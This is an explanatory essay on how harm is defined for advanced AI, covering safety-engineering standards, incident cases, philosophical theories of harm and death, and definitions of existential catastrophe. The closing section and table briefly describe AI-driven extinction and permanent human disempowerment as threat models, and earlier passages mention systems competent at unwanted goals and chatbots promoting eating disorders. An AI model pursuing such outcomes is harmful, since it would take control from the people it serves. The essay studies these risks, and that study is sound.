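# Kinds of harm from advanced AI: existential, epistemic, societal and intergenerational

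## Harm, hazard and failure in safety engineering

A harm framework is a list of the kinds of harm that a law, company policy or safety assessment is meant to prevent, usually with a scale for grading their severity. Machinery standards contain such lists, as do the policies AI companies use to decide whether to release a model. Assessors look for the harms on the list, companies pay for protection against them, and regulators block products because of them, while unlisted harms tend to go unmeasured.

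The harms that safety engineers listed for aircraft, weapons, factories and power stations were death, injury, property damage and, later, environmental damage. Advanced AI has led to proposals for four more kinds. Existential catastrophe means human extinction, or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Epistemic harm is damage to the ability of people or societies to form, check and share true beliefs. Societal harm is damage to an interest that people hold in common, such as fair elections or the rule of law. Intergenerational harm falls on people who will live later. People who work on AI disagree about whether these belong on the same list, and they mostly argue using terms that safety engineers defined first.

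### The standard terms

The usual starting point is *Safety aspects* (2014), also called Guide 51, in which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC advise people who draft safety standards for particular products. It defines harm as injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, which the guide does not define separately.

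The blade of a bread slicer is a hazard for as long as the machine exists. If the guard works loose while somebody is cleaning the slicer, that is a hazardous event, and a cut hand is the harm. Severity is how bad the cut is. The probability of harm depends on how often hands come near the blade, how often the guard works loose, and whether the cleaner has a chance to pull away in time. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, warn that many writers on AI use risk, hazard and harm interchangeably, and that the differences matter for settling questions of intention and responsibility.

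Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". A safe product can therefore still hurt someone. ISO/IEC recommend writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" so that buyers don't take "safety" as a guarantee. The definition also includes a value judgement based on the values of people alive now.

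The definition of harm does not mention failure, but the definition of a safety-critical system does. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) follows the computer scientist John Knight in defining a safety-critical system as one whose failure could kill people, do significant damage to property or damage the environment. The paper argues that frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, meet that definition in some deployments. A model presumably meets it when helping to run an intensive care ward, but not when drafting wedding speeches. From here on, a system failure means that a system does not do what its makers specified, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

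### A military severity scale

Engineers need a scale to rank harms, and a classic one is in the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. It defines a mishap as an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. The standard grades possible mishaps into four categories.

| Category | People | Environment | Money |
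|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness costing at least one work day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to under $1 million |
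| Negligible | Injury or illness costing no work day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

The assessor assigns a mishap to the highest category it reaches in any one column, then rates its probability on a scale from Frequent down to Improbable, and combines the two into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. A sixth probability level, Eliminated, applies only when designers have removed the hazard altogether. Training, warnings and protective equipment are not enough to qualify.

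The Department of Defense places a mishap in its top category if it causes one death or a loss of ten million dollars. This does not imply that the department values the two equally. The dollar thresholds can also be changed, and the 2012 revision raised them.

The scale has two faults when applied to the newer kinds of harm. It has no category above Catastrophic, so one death, ten thousand deaths and the end of the species would all receive the same rating. Treating severity as an open-ended quantity would avoid this, but Feakins and colleagues point out that severity then appears to be infinite given even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe. The scale also grades each mishap separately. If a product left millions of users slightly worse informed, with no single incident to point to, an assessor could at best log the harm as Negligible and Frequent. Severity scales built for AI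 try to repair one or both of these faults.

### Failure without harm, and harm without failure

Failure and harm can occur separately, although they often occur together and are easy to treat as one thing. Several of the cases below come from *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past technological disasters.

| | Harm | No reported harm |
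|---|---|---|
| System failure | The Therac-25 radiation machine, which killed and injured patients in the 1980s | Waymo's driverless cars entering a freeway construction closure in 2026 |
| No system failure | A model that allocated medical care using cost as a measure of need | A flight subsystem aboard the KC-46 tanker, by Boeing's account |

The Therac-25 was a hospital machine that gave patients radiation doses nobody had prescribed, and several died. Kroll and colleagues put much of the blame on confidence in the machine's design and poor risk assessment by operators and regulators, which led them to discount or ignore the incidents.

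On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around the highway patrol cars holding back traffic (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted. The regulator was still sensible to act, because the same behaviour could have killed someone if a road crew had been in the way, and waiting for an injury would have meant recognising the hazard too late.

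A system can cause harm without failing, as a machine-learning model used in US healthcare did. The model helped to decide which high-risk patients should receive care, and it used each patient's healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because of long-standing inequalities, Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. Its developers had explicitly worried about bias but did not see that their choice of stand-in had reintroduced it.

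The choice of measure can fairly be described as a failure in itself. Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that it serves its intended purpose. The care model could pass verification and still fail validation. But if every harmful outcome counts as proof of a faulty specification, harm without failure becomes impossible by definition, and the word "failure" no longer helps engineers locate the problem. The Department of Defense's 2012 standard already recognized harm without failure. Its definition of "mishap" includes negative environmental impacts from planned events, so a weapons test that goes exactly to plan but poisons a stream counts as one.

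A system's safe record in one setting can be poor evidence of its safety in another. When Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful performance in the KC-46, a military tanker, was sufficient evidence of safety. The airliner's version differed in key ways, and nobody told the pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year.

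A harm can be clear even when it is hard to classify. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system had been helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Both accounts could be true. If the software handled outdated records as specified, the children died without any software failure, and the fault lay in how people, data and software worked together.

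### Reliability and competence

Nancy Leveson, an engineer whose work Kroll and colleagues draw on throughout, made accidents that occur without any component failing central to the study of safety. Such accidents can happen because a system's behaviour depends on how its parts interact, including the people who operate and manage it. She therefore describes safety as emergent, meaning that it is a property of the whole system and can't be found by inspecting the parts one at a time. Safety also differs from reliability, which means consistently doing what the specification requires. A driverless car that never leaves the garage is unreliable but safe.

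Leveson's point counts against a common way of calculating risk, in which analysts multiply together the chances that each of several components will fail, get a very small number, and set the danger aside. Kroll and colleagues object that this gives a false sense of control, especially when the figures come from the manufacturer or assume proper maintenance. They think developers make the same mistake when they assess AI. A benchmark score for fairness, robustness or alignment describes a component, so good scores are, in their view, necessary but not enough to establish that the deployed system is safe. Using one large model for most of the work does not solve the problem, because the interactions still occur inside what looks like a single component.

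*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the calculation but changing its inputs. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the likelihood and severity of bad outcomes by tracing the chains of events that lead to them. It gained prominence in the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to find the sequences that could damage a reactor core. For a power grid, an analyst can map the generators, lines and transformers and combine their known failure rates. A neural network can't be divided into parts in this way, and there is little history of failures to count. Assessors using the adapted method therefore estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their reasoning for each estimate.

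They also look for both incompetence-based and competence-based hazards. An incompetence-based hazard arises when a system seems to try to do something people want but fails because of its limits or errors. A competence-based hazard arises when a system's abilities let it succeed at something people do not want.

Harm from incompetence is much easier to test for than harm from competence, because an evaluator who knows what the right answer looks like can measure accuracy or robustness and count the errors. To test for harm from competence, the evaluator has to foresee which of the many things a capable system does well would hurt somebody. Researchers have built tests for particular dangers such as deception, but covering the whole range is harder. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to produce the larger harms. They have no count of incidents to support this forecast, but their reasoning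 is plausible, since an inept system seldom gets far with a cyberattack. They also warn that a system can be competent in some ways and incompetent in others. One that plans very well but understands side effects poorly can carry out an unsafe plan with great skill.

Competence and incompetence correspond only roughly to the two rows of the table. A chatbot that gives expert instructions for something dangerous shows competence, but if its developer had forbidden such answers, it has also failed to meet its specification.

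### How the list has grown

Safety engineers' definition of harm has changed. In the first edition of Guide 51, ISO/IEC defined harm as physical injury or damage to health or property. The 1999 edition added damage to the environment, and Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in an online technical dictionary, still uses that edition's wording. The 2014 edition dropped the word "physical" before "injury". Its foreword lists the main changes without specifically mentioning this one, but on a plain reading the definition now includes injuries to the mind.

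Practice changed more slowly than the wording. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) describe a tradition that concentrated on direct, immediate and often physical damage, such as deaths, broken bones and burns. It counted severe psychological injury such as trauma, but not anxiety or loneliness. They use the psychologist Nick Haslam's idea of concept creep to trace how the meaning of "safety" has widened since people began to apply it to AI. A concept creeps vertically when it expands to include milder cases of the same thing, and horizontally when it expands to include new kinds of thing. Bullying, for example, once meant deliberate, repeated aggression by a more powerful child. The concept crept vertically to cover single or unintended acts, and horizontally to cover adults at work and people online. Fearnley and Habli say AI safety has crept vertically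 to include mental wellbeing, and horizontally to include systemic injustice and existential risk.

They take no position on whether this wider notion of safety is progress or decline. It requires developers to state which harms they have in mind and why, which helps anyone reading a safety argument, but it has also set factions within the field against each other.

Feakins and colleagues, writing from the same tradition, now describe hazards as things that could cause physical, environmental "or increasingly some psychological harm". They also report a shift, marked by the arrival of AI in safety-critical settings, towards sociotechnical thinking, in which engineers study a system together with the people and institutions that build and use it. This wider scope makes it harder to decide where to draw lines. Some safety arguments for frontier AI count only catastrophes, which one influential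 proposal defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether, on that approach, a slightly wrong goal learned by a model becomes a hazardous event only when the damage reaches billions. Under Guide 51, the flaw would be a hazard from the start, because a hazard is any potential source of harm, and the scale of the harm is considered afterwards, as severity. They also ask who decides which hazards count, which is harder to answer.

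Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, asked whether their profession could realistically take on the intangible harms of AI. The most detailed reply is *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), a draft by ten researchers, including Habli and McDermid. It proposes that the profession cover psychological harm but not systemic harm.

Safety engineers already study mental strain, but mainly as a cause of physical accidents, as when a crowded cockpit display slows a pilot's reactions. Fearnley and colleagues want them to treat psychological damage as a harm in its own right. They cite the precedent of social media, where British online safety law now defines harm as physical or psychological. They also cite a test in which ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Snapchat's My AI promoted eating disorders in response to 23 per cent of prompts on the subject. Those products have changed a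 great deal since, so the figure is no guide to current models, but it does show that assessors can measure the hazard. Another of their examples involves no malfunction, and the harm could grow as the system improves. Dora, an automated voice assistant, holds routine telephone consultations with patients of Britain's National Health Service. Researchers who studied it warned that if Dora takes all the easy cases, clinicians will see only the difficult ones and may burn out sooner.

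The draft argues against treating systemic harm, such as discrimination across a whole society or the erosion of democratic norms, as a safety issue. Its practical argument is that these harms are indirect and slow, they depend on politics, culture and economics, and no test of a model's outputs will reveal them, so the usual steps of identifying, analysing and evaluating a risk are hard to apply. Its conceptual argument is that safety would come to cover every other concern. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that its declaration stretched the word to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the trend to making the US workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination and for retaining workers after layoffs.

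The practical argument concerns only what safety engineers can assess with their present methods, and leaves open whether the damage is harm and whether somebody should be preventing it. Environmental damage was once outside those methods too, and as Fearnley and colleagues note, engineers brought it in by working with outside specialists. Psychological harm is not a neat category either. The draft's definition is broad enough to include passing frustration and sadness, and relies on a later judgement about which risks are acceptable to screen out the trivial. A similar screen could in principle serve for systemic harm, but only if someone could estimate the risk. In the meantime, Fearnley and colleagues assign the rest to what they call ethical AI, a broader undertaking that covers social, moral, cultural, political and economic harm. In effect, they propose two lists of harms, with different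 people responsible for each.

Other specialists differ on which harms to include. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* lists physical, psychological and social harm as possible consequences when AI fails. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors trace risks through to individuals, society and the biosphere, and they count "collective epistemics", a society's shared means of knowing things, among the things that can be damaged. Kroll and colleagues accept a broad range of harms to individuals and groups but reject talk of existential risk from future AI, which they think draws attention away from how risk arises in specific, real systems. These specialists share a vocabulary and largely agree on how accidents happen, but they disagree about what else counts as harm. The definitions in the standards cannot settle the disagreement, because they name what can be damaged without explaining what makes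 a change for the worse count as harm to someone.

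## What it is to harm someone

Safety engineers don't need a theory of harm as long as everyone recognises the injuries on their list, such as a cut hand. It is less clear whether a chatbot harms a pupil who learns less from it than she would have from a teacher, or whether a company harms anyone by releasing a dangerous tool that a rival was about to release anyway. Philosophers have argued over cases like these for decades. Every harm framework relies on some answer, usually an unstated one, and that answer affects which of the newer harms the framework can include.

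The word "harm" covers both a condition and an act. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh imagines that Ann throws a stone at Bob and breaks his nose. One can ask what makes Bob's condition a harmed one, and also what makes it true that Ann harmed him. Someone can be in a harmed condition without another person having caused it. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, holds that an avalanche can bring someone harm in the same sense as an attacker who inflicts similar injuries. Lists of harms mostly describe conditions like Bob's, while blame and liability also depend on who caused them.

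### Worse off than otherwise

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if she would have been better off had it not happened. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) calls this the most widely accepted definition. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended an influential version in *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming* (1986). In one of his examples, which the essay *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?* quotes, a negligent motorist runs over a pregnant woman and damages the fetus. The child is born months later unable to walk. The motorist has harmed the child, because the child would otherwise have been better off.

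Harming someone means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, even if they are no worse off than before. Suppose a boy is recovering from a long illness when his mother secretly gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. He is no worse off than the day before, but she has harmed him, because he would have recovered. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, use this case against definitions that compare a person's condition only with their past.

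On the comparative account, a lost job, a missed flight or a false belief can count as a harm if it makes the person's life go worse. The account has no fixed list of harms, so someone who accepts it has no principled reason to limit harm to injury and damage.

The best-known problem for the comparative account is pre-emption, where one event causes a bad outcome that another would otherwise have caused. The philosopher Ben Bradley imagines that Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive. He would have been just as dead without the heart attack, so on the comparative account it did not harm him, which is hard to believe. The account also allows a wrongdoer to make his own act harmless by being ready to do something worse. In a case from Johansson and Risberg, the Joker sprays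 tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, and would otherwise have sprayed both.

The same puzzle arises in law. Kamm (2003) asks whether liability for a wrongful injury should depend on the victim's condition before the injury or on how the victim would have fared without it, when another injury was coming anyway.

The comparative account also has difficulty with cases of failing to benefit someone. Suppose Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Most people would say Batman merely didn't do him a favour.

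Bradley thought both problems were serious enough to justify abandoning the concept of harm. He wrote that it should "go the way of phlogiston", the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. Legislators can't easily abandon the concept. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the European Union's AI Act.

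They try to rescue the concept with a better test of causation. To find out whether the heart attack caused Batman's death, they imagine that it didn't happen while holding fixed some other fact about what did. The cannonball did not kill Batman, since he was already dead when it arrived. If that fact is held fixed and the heart attack is removed, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. On their definition, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for that person than an alternative outcome and that also falls below a default level of well-being, which is whatever level is appropriate in the context. Going without the golf clubs does not harm Robin under this definition, because he had no reason to expect any and is still at his default without them.

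Richens and colleagues object that this test counts too many cases as harm. In their example, a soldier is drowning, and an officer with a duty to help him stays on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The soldier dies. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper never fired, the soldier would have survived a rescue attempt. The officer therefore harmed him on the definition of Beckers and colleagues, even though the soldier was going to die whatever the officer did.

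Richens and colleagues prefer to measure two quantities. Direct harm excludes an act's effect on what other people do next, and total harm includes it. They support this distinction with two stories. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob just before a better thief would have stolen two. In the other, Bob's captor is about to torture him to death, and Alice, who can't reach Bob, shoots him to spare him the torture. The chains of cause and effect are identical, but people tend to say that Alice harms Bob by robbing him and not by shooting him. Richens and colleagues conclude that people are judging direct harm in the robbery and total harm in the shooting.

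If the company's dangerous tool helps fraudsters and a rival would have released an equivalent a week later, the total harm of releasing it may be close to zero, while the direct harm is all the fraud committed with it. If both companies reason from total harm, each can truthfully say it made nobody worse off, even though many people lost their savings. This is a good reason for a framework meant for several competing companies to record direct harm, even where a company also reports the total.

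### Being in a bad state

The main alternative is the non-comparative account, on which harming someone means causing them to be in a bad state. In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, Harman (2004) argues that an act harms a person if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, whatever would have happened otherwise. Harman wanted a definition that also covered people who would not have existed without the act.

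When a surgeon cuts open a patient's abdomen to remove a swollen appendix, the operation does no harm overall on the comparative account, because the patient would otherwise have suffered worse pain and died. Harman says the operation does harm the patient, but the surgeon is justified because leaving the appendix would be much worse. She thinks people deny the harm because they are sure the operation is permissible and confuse being permissible with being harmless. Shiffrin makes a similar point about amputation. A surgeon may be right to amputate a leg to save a life, but the missing leg still gives other people strong reasons to provide pain relief and an artificial limb.

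"Non-comparative" is a slightly misleading name for Harman's view, because she accepts that a state may have to be bad by comparison with something. She proposes life in a healthy body, including a normal human lifespan, as the comparison. She denies that the comparison must be with what would have happened without the act. Cases involving heart attacks and cannonballs are then no longer a problem, because a man who dies at forty falls short of a normal lifespan even if something else was about to kill him.

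Her list closely resembles the one in the safety standards and has the same gap. Shiffrin objects that many harms do not affect health, and that bodily health is the wrong standard for explaining why rape is harmful. She proposes that a harm is a condition that severely conflicts with a person's will, or that leaves a wide gulf between her will and her life.

Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, gives counterexamples to the view that harming someone means interfering with their will. Mice probably don't have wills, but people can certainly harm them. Someone who breaks your arm while you are unconscious and restores it before you wake has harmed you, although nothing interfered with your will at the time. And a parent who orders a child out of the mud interferes with the child's will without harming the child.

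Rabenberg also objects more generally that any definition based on bad states misses harms that leave a person in a state that isn't bad. A billionaire who loses a thousand dollars suffers a small harm but remains extremely well off. A genius whose intelligence is reduced to average by a brain injury suffers a serious harm, although average intelligence is not a bad state. The same problem arises for societies. If very well-informed people became only moderately well informed, an assessor looking for bad states would not count the change as a harm.

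Causing someone to be in a bad state doesn't always harm them. Rabenberg imagines a magician who gives an amputee a new arm that aches and often goes numb. The magician is responsible for the arm's poor condition, but it is much better than no arm. Rabenberg concludes that one has to know something about how a state came about before calling it a harm.

Johansson and Risberg think both accounts fail, and offer a simpler one: to harm someone is to affect her well-being adversely. They do not analyse "adversely affect", and they grant that their account may be less illuminating than its rivals. Their account is probably true, but it is not much help to an assessor who wants to know how to tell when a product has affected somebody adversely.

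Safety practice treats harm both as being in a bad state and as being worse off than one would otherwise have been. The US military's severity table lists bad states such as death and permanent disability, which an investigator can check for after an accident without asking what would have happened otherwise. A drug trial compares treated patients with untreated ones. Comparison is hard to avoid when many small effects are spread over a large population, because there may be no single person whose state anyone would call bad.

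### Calculating expected harm

Richens and colleagues turned the comparative account into a formula. They give each outcome a utility, U, which is a number for how good the outcome is for the person affected. They also choose a default action to compare with, such as giving no treatment. The harm of an action is the amount by which the person's actual utility falls short of what the default action would have given that same person, and it is zero if there is no shortfall. Averaging over everything that might happen gives

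expected harm = E[ max(0, U(default) − U(actual)) ]

where E means the average, weighted by probability. The "max" stops one patient's gain from cancelling another patient's loss. Expected benefit is the same expression with the two utilities swapped, and expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in average utility between the action and the default.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Drug A saves 60 per cent of the patients who would have died and has no effect on anyone else. Drug B kills 20 per cent of patients, regardless of whether they would have recovered untreated, and cures the rest. U is 1 for a patient who lives and 0 for one who dies. For every 1,000 patients, the results are as follows.

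| | Of the 500 who would have lived untreated | Of the 500 who would have died untreated | Total survivors | Expected harm per patient | Expected benefit per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 500 live | 0 live | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Drug A | 500 live | 300 live | 800 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Drug B | 400 live | 400 live | 800 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Both drugs raise survival from 50 to 80 per cent. Everyone who dies after taking drug A would have died anyway. Out of every 1,000 people who take drug B, it kills 100 who would have lived without it, but it also saves 100 more than drug A would.

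According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer drug A, but a decision rule based only on survival rates ranks the two drugs equally. The researchers therefore propose subtracting a penalty from each outcome's utility: the harm multiplied by λ, a number for how averse the decision-maker is to harm. Drug A then scores 0.8 and drug B scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so drug A scores higher whenever λ is above zero. When they used the method to choose drug doses, with a model learned from clinical trial data, the doses were significantly less harmful than the standard method's and no less effective.

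The formula does not supply a value for λ, and the case for making it greater than zero is a moral one. Shiffrin argues that preventing harm matters more than providing benefits, even somewhat larger ones. A surgeon may break an unconscious patient's arm to save her life, but not to give her a great advantage she never asked for.

In practice, an ordinary trial can't distinguish the drugs. Investigators would see 50 per cent mortality in the untreated group and 20 per cent in the treated group, whichever drug they were testing, and they can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Based on those death rates alone, the expected harm could be anything from 0 (if every patient who died on the drug would have died anyway) to 0.2 (if all of them would have lived). Narrowing the range requires a causal model of how the drug works. Pharmacologists can often supply one for a new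 medicine, but nobody has a comparable model of how a chatbot affects what a population believes.

### Choosing the default

The formula also needs a default action, and Beckers and colleagues object to that. For example, a doctor might follow the clinical guidelines and prescribe a medicine that causes a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the patient's original complaint. The obvious default is to follow the guidelines. Since the doctor did that, the formula gives a harm of zero, although the medicine clearly harmed the patient. Beckers and colleagues' own definition avoids this by comparing the patient's outcome with a default level of well-being, which no particular action has to produce.

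Richens and colleagues reply that the question about the allergic patient is what the medicine did, so the right default is no treatment. If a doctor fails to give a patient the treatment that guidelines require, the right default is that treatment. The researchers offer no general method for choosing a default and think none exists, because a question about harm is incomplete until someone specifies the comparison.

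Beckers and colleagues have no general rule either, and they see this flexibility as an advantage. A diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters' income depends on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received a new set of golf clubs every season for years, Batman would harm him by keeping the clubs.

A harder case involves a driverless car that detects a stationary vehicle ahead and will hit it in eight seconds. Its designers assume that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so instead of alerting Bob, who is in the driving seat, the car steers into the safety fence. Bob is hurt, though less badly than he would have been in the collision. If the car's only options were the fence and the collision, it harmed Bob but spared him something worse. Bob says the car could also have alerted him, and that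 he would then have swerved around the obstacle and escaped unhurt. The definition doesn't settle who is right, but it shows that the disagreement is about what the car could have done.

The US healthcare model that used costs as a measure of illness underestimated the needs of Black patients. Whether it harmed them depends on the default. It did if the default is a model that measured illness directly, but if the default is no programme of extra care at all, it only failed to benefit those it passed over. The first default is better, because the hospitals had taken on the job of finding the patients who most needed help. But if a framework doesn't specify a default, a developer who wanted a clean record could choose the second.

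### Why death counts as a harm

Death is at the top of nearly every severity scale, but it is hard to explain why it harms the person who dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002, last revised July 2026) uses a letter by the Greek philosopher Epicurus to reconstruct the classic argument that it does not. According to the argument, only pleasant experiences are good for us in themselves, and only painful ones are bad in themselves. Anything else is bad for us only if it leads to something bad in itself. Being dead is not an experience and does not lead to any, so it can't be bad for the person who is dead. The argument allows that dying painfully can be bad, but it implies that killing people painlessly in their sleep does them no harm.

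Thomas Nagel's essay "Death" (1970) challenges the claim that a thing is bad for us only if it leads to something bad, since a thing can also be bad because it prevents something good. An anaesthetic that makes a patient sleep through an operation is good for her because it spares her pain, but the same drug would be bad for her if it made her sleep through her daughter's wedding. On the deprivation account, death is bad in the way that missing the wedding is bad, and how bad it is depends on what the person would otherwise have had. The encyclopedia's example is Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. If she would have had 25 good years followed by five poor ones, her death seriously harms her. If those 25 years would have been miserable, it may have been good for her.

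Epicurus's defenders ask when death harms Hilda. It can't be before she dies, since she hasn't yet lost anything, and afterwards she no longer exists to be worse off. Some philosophers answer that a person can be worse off at times when she doesn't exist. Broome (2008), in *What is your life worth?*, gives a neater reply. He accepts that there is no time at which death harms you but denies that this makes death harmless. Hilda's life as a whole contains less good than it would have contained if she had lived longer, and we can make that comparison without saying when the harm occurs. This reply is convincing for anyone who already thinks in terms of whole lives. Epicureans need not think that way, and Voorhoeve (2018), in *Epicurus on Pleasure, a Complete Life, and Death*, argues that their view of what makes a life complete lets them value pleasure without regarding death as a loss.

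The deprivation account is an application of the comparative account, so it also has trouble distinguishing harming someone from failing to benefit them. Suppose a man with a winning lottery ticket decides to give it to you, but dies of a stroke before he can hand it over. His death has deprived you of a fortune, but it seems odd to say that it harmed you. Nagel suggested that losing a possibility is a misfortune only if the possibility was realistic enough. By that test, dying at 25 is usually a misfortune, because another thirty years of life is a realistic prospect for most people of that age.

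If the non-comparative account defined harm only by states that are bad in themselves, painless killing would be harmless, because being dead is not usually thought to be such a state. Harman avoids this by including a normal lifespan in her standard of health. Early death then counts as a harm, but a peaceful death at 95 is not a harm merely because it is a death. On the deprivation account, it could still be a harm if the person would have enjoyed being 96.

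The military severity scale puts any death in its top category regardless of all this. That is sensible for an engineer, who can't know which lives a faulty valve would cut short or how they would have gone. Extinction would deprive everyone alive at the time in the same way, whatever else might be lost.

### Who can be harmed

Bradley thought a good definition of harm should allow for victims other than healthy adult humans. People are the clearest case, including children who suffer from something done before they were born. Animals are nearly as clear, since they can feel pain and lose years of life. Rabenberg regards death as the standard example of a serious harm and points out that it doesn't happen only to persons. Plants are a harder case. Shiffrin accepts that damage harms a plant in an ordinary sense of the word, but sets that sense aside as an extended use.

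The comparative account applies only to things that can fare better or worse. A shoe, the encyclopedia's example, doesn't qualify. It has no level of welfare, not even zero, because it can't fare well or badly. Damage to property is still harm under the safety standards, and the natural explanation is that the owner is worse off. But a poisoned stream may have no owner. The harm could be to the fish and the people who drink from it, or to the stream itself. The standards list damage to the environment without specifying which.

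A similar question is whether a society, including its groups and institutions, can suffer harm beyond what its members suffer. When a factory closes, it may be enough to add up the losses of the people in the town. A court that loses its independence is harder to assess this way, because it works less well as a court even before it has wronged any litigant. Whether that is bad for the court itself, or only for the people who may one day need it, depends on the answer to this question.

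Some people would add AI systems to the list of possible victims. On Epicurus's view, an AI system could be harmed only if it had experiences. If having one's desires thwarted is bad in itself, as some philosophers believe, then a system that really had desires could be harmed even if it felt nothing. Shiffrin's definition has the stranger implication that a system with a will of its own could be harmed but a mouse might not be. Even if a system can be harmed, switching it off need not be like killing it. According to the encyclopedia, a frozen embryo isn't dead, because warming it can restart its vital activities. Similarly, a developer who keeps a copy of a model can start it running again.

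## Existential harm

Human extinction would kill everyone alive, and philosophers who study existential catastrophe think it would also deprive humanity of its future. Without that second loss, extinction would not need its own category, only a higher grade on existing severity scales, nearly all of which already put death at the top. These philosophers also think humanity could lose its future while billions of people lived on.

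### Three ways to lose the future

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. He called a danger endurable if people can recover from it or cope with the results, and terminal if it kills or permanently cripples them. A car theft and a fatal car crash are both personal dangers, but only the crash is terminal. An existential risk is terminal for the whole world. It would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be terminal for many of its victims, but it would not qualify as an existential risk because humanity could eventually recover.

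The 2015 IEET essay *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* criticizes writers for using "existential risk" in two senses, sometimes for extinction alone and sometimes for any lasting loss of potential and quality of life. This ambiguity can still lead two people to think they disagree about existential risk from AI when one means extinction and the other means a permanent dictatorship.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept both halves of his definition and tied them to "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable. Extinction is premature if it comes before that point. It is also an existential catastrophe if a civilisation survives but stagnates permanently before reaching maturity, reaches it in a hopelessly flawed form, or reaches it and then ruins what comes next. By "humanity" he means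 intelligent life that began on Earth, so descendants too changed to count as *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a simpler definition in *The Precipice* (2020), which Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) paraphrases as extinction or "an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive". Ord does not tie potential to a level of technology. Bostrom would count a contented farming society that lasted a million years without building a spacecraft as permanent stagnation, but whether this outcome is an existential harm is debatable under Ord's definition.

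Under either definition, humanity can lose its future by dying out, by collapsing and never rebuilding, or by getting stuck in a bad state it can't leave. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) analyses how AI might lead to each, with permanent disempowerment as the bad state.

| Outcome | What humanity has lost | Could billions of healthy people remain? | What an assessor must explain |
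|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Every living human | No | Why nobody survives anywhere |
| Unrecoverable collapse | The capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation | Perhaps not billions, but people remain | Why the survivors could never rebuild |
| Permanent disempowerment | Meaningful influence over its own future | Yes | Why people could never regain that influence |

An assessor can't judge whether a catastrophe is existential from the number of deaths alone, because extinction is the only kind of existential catastrophe defined by deaths. Humanity could recover from a disaster that killed billions of people, and it could be permanently disempowered while its population remained large and prosperous.

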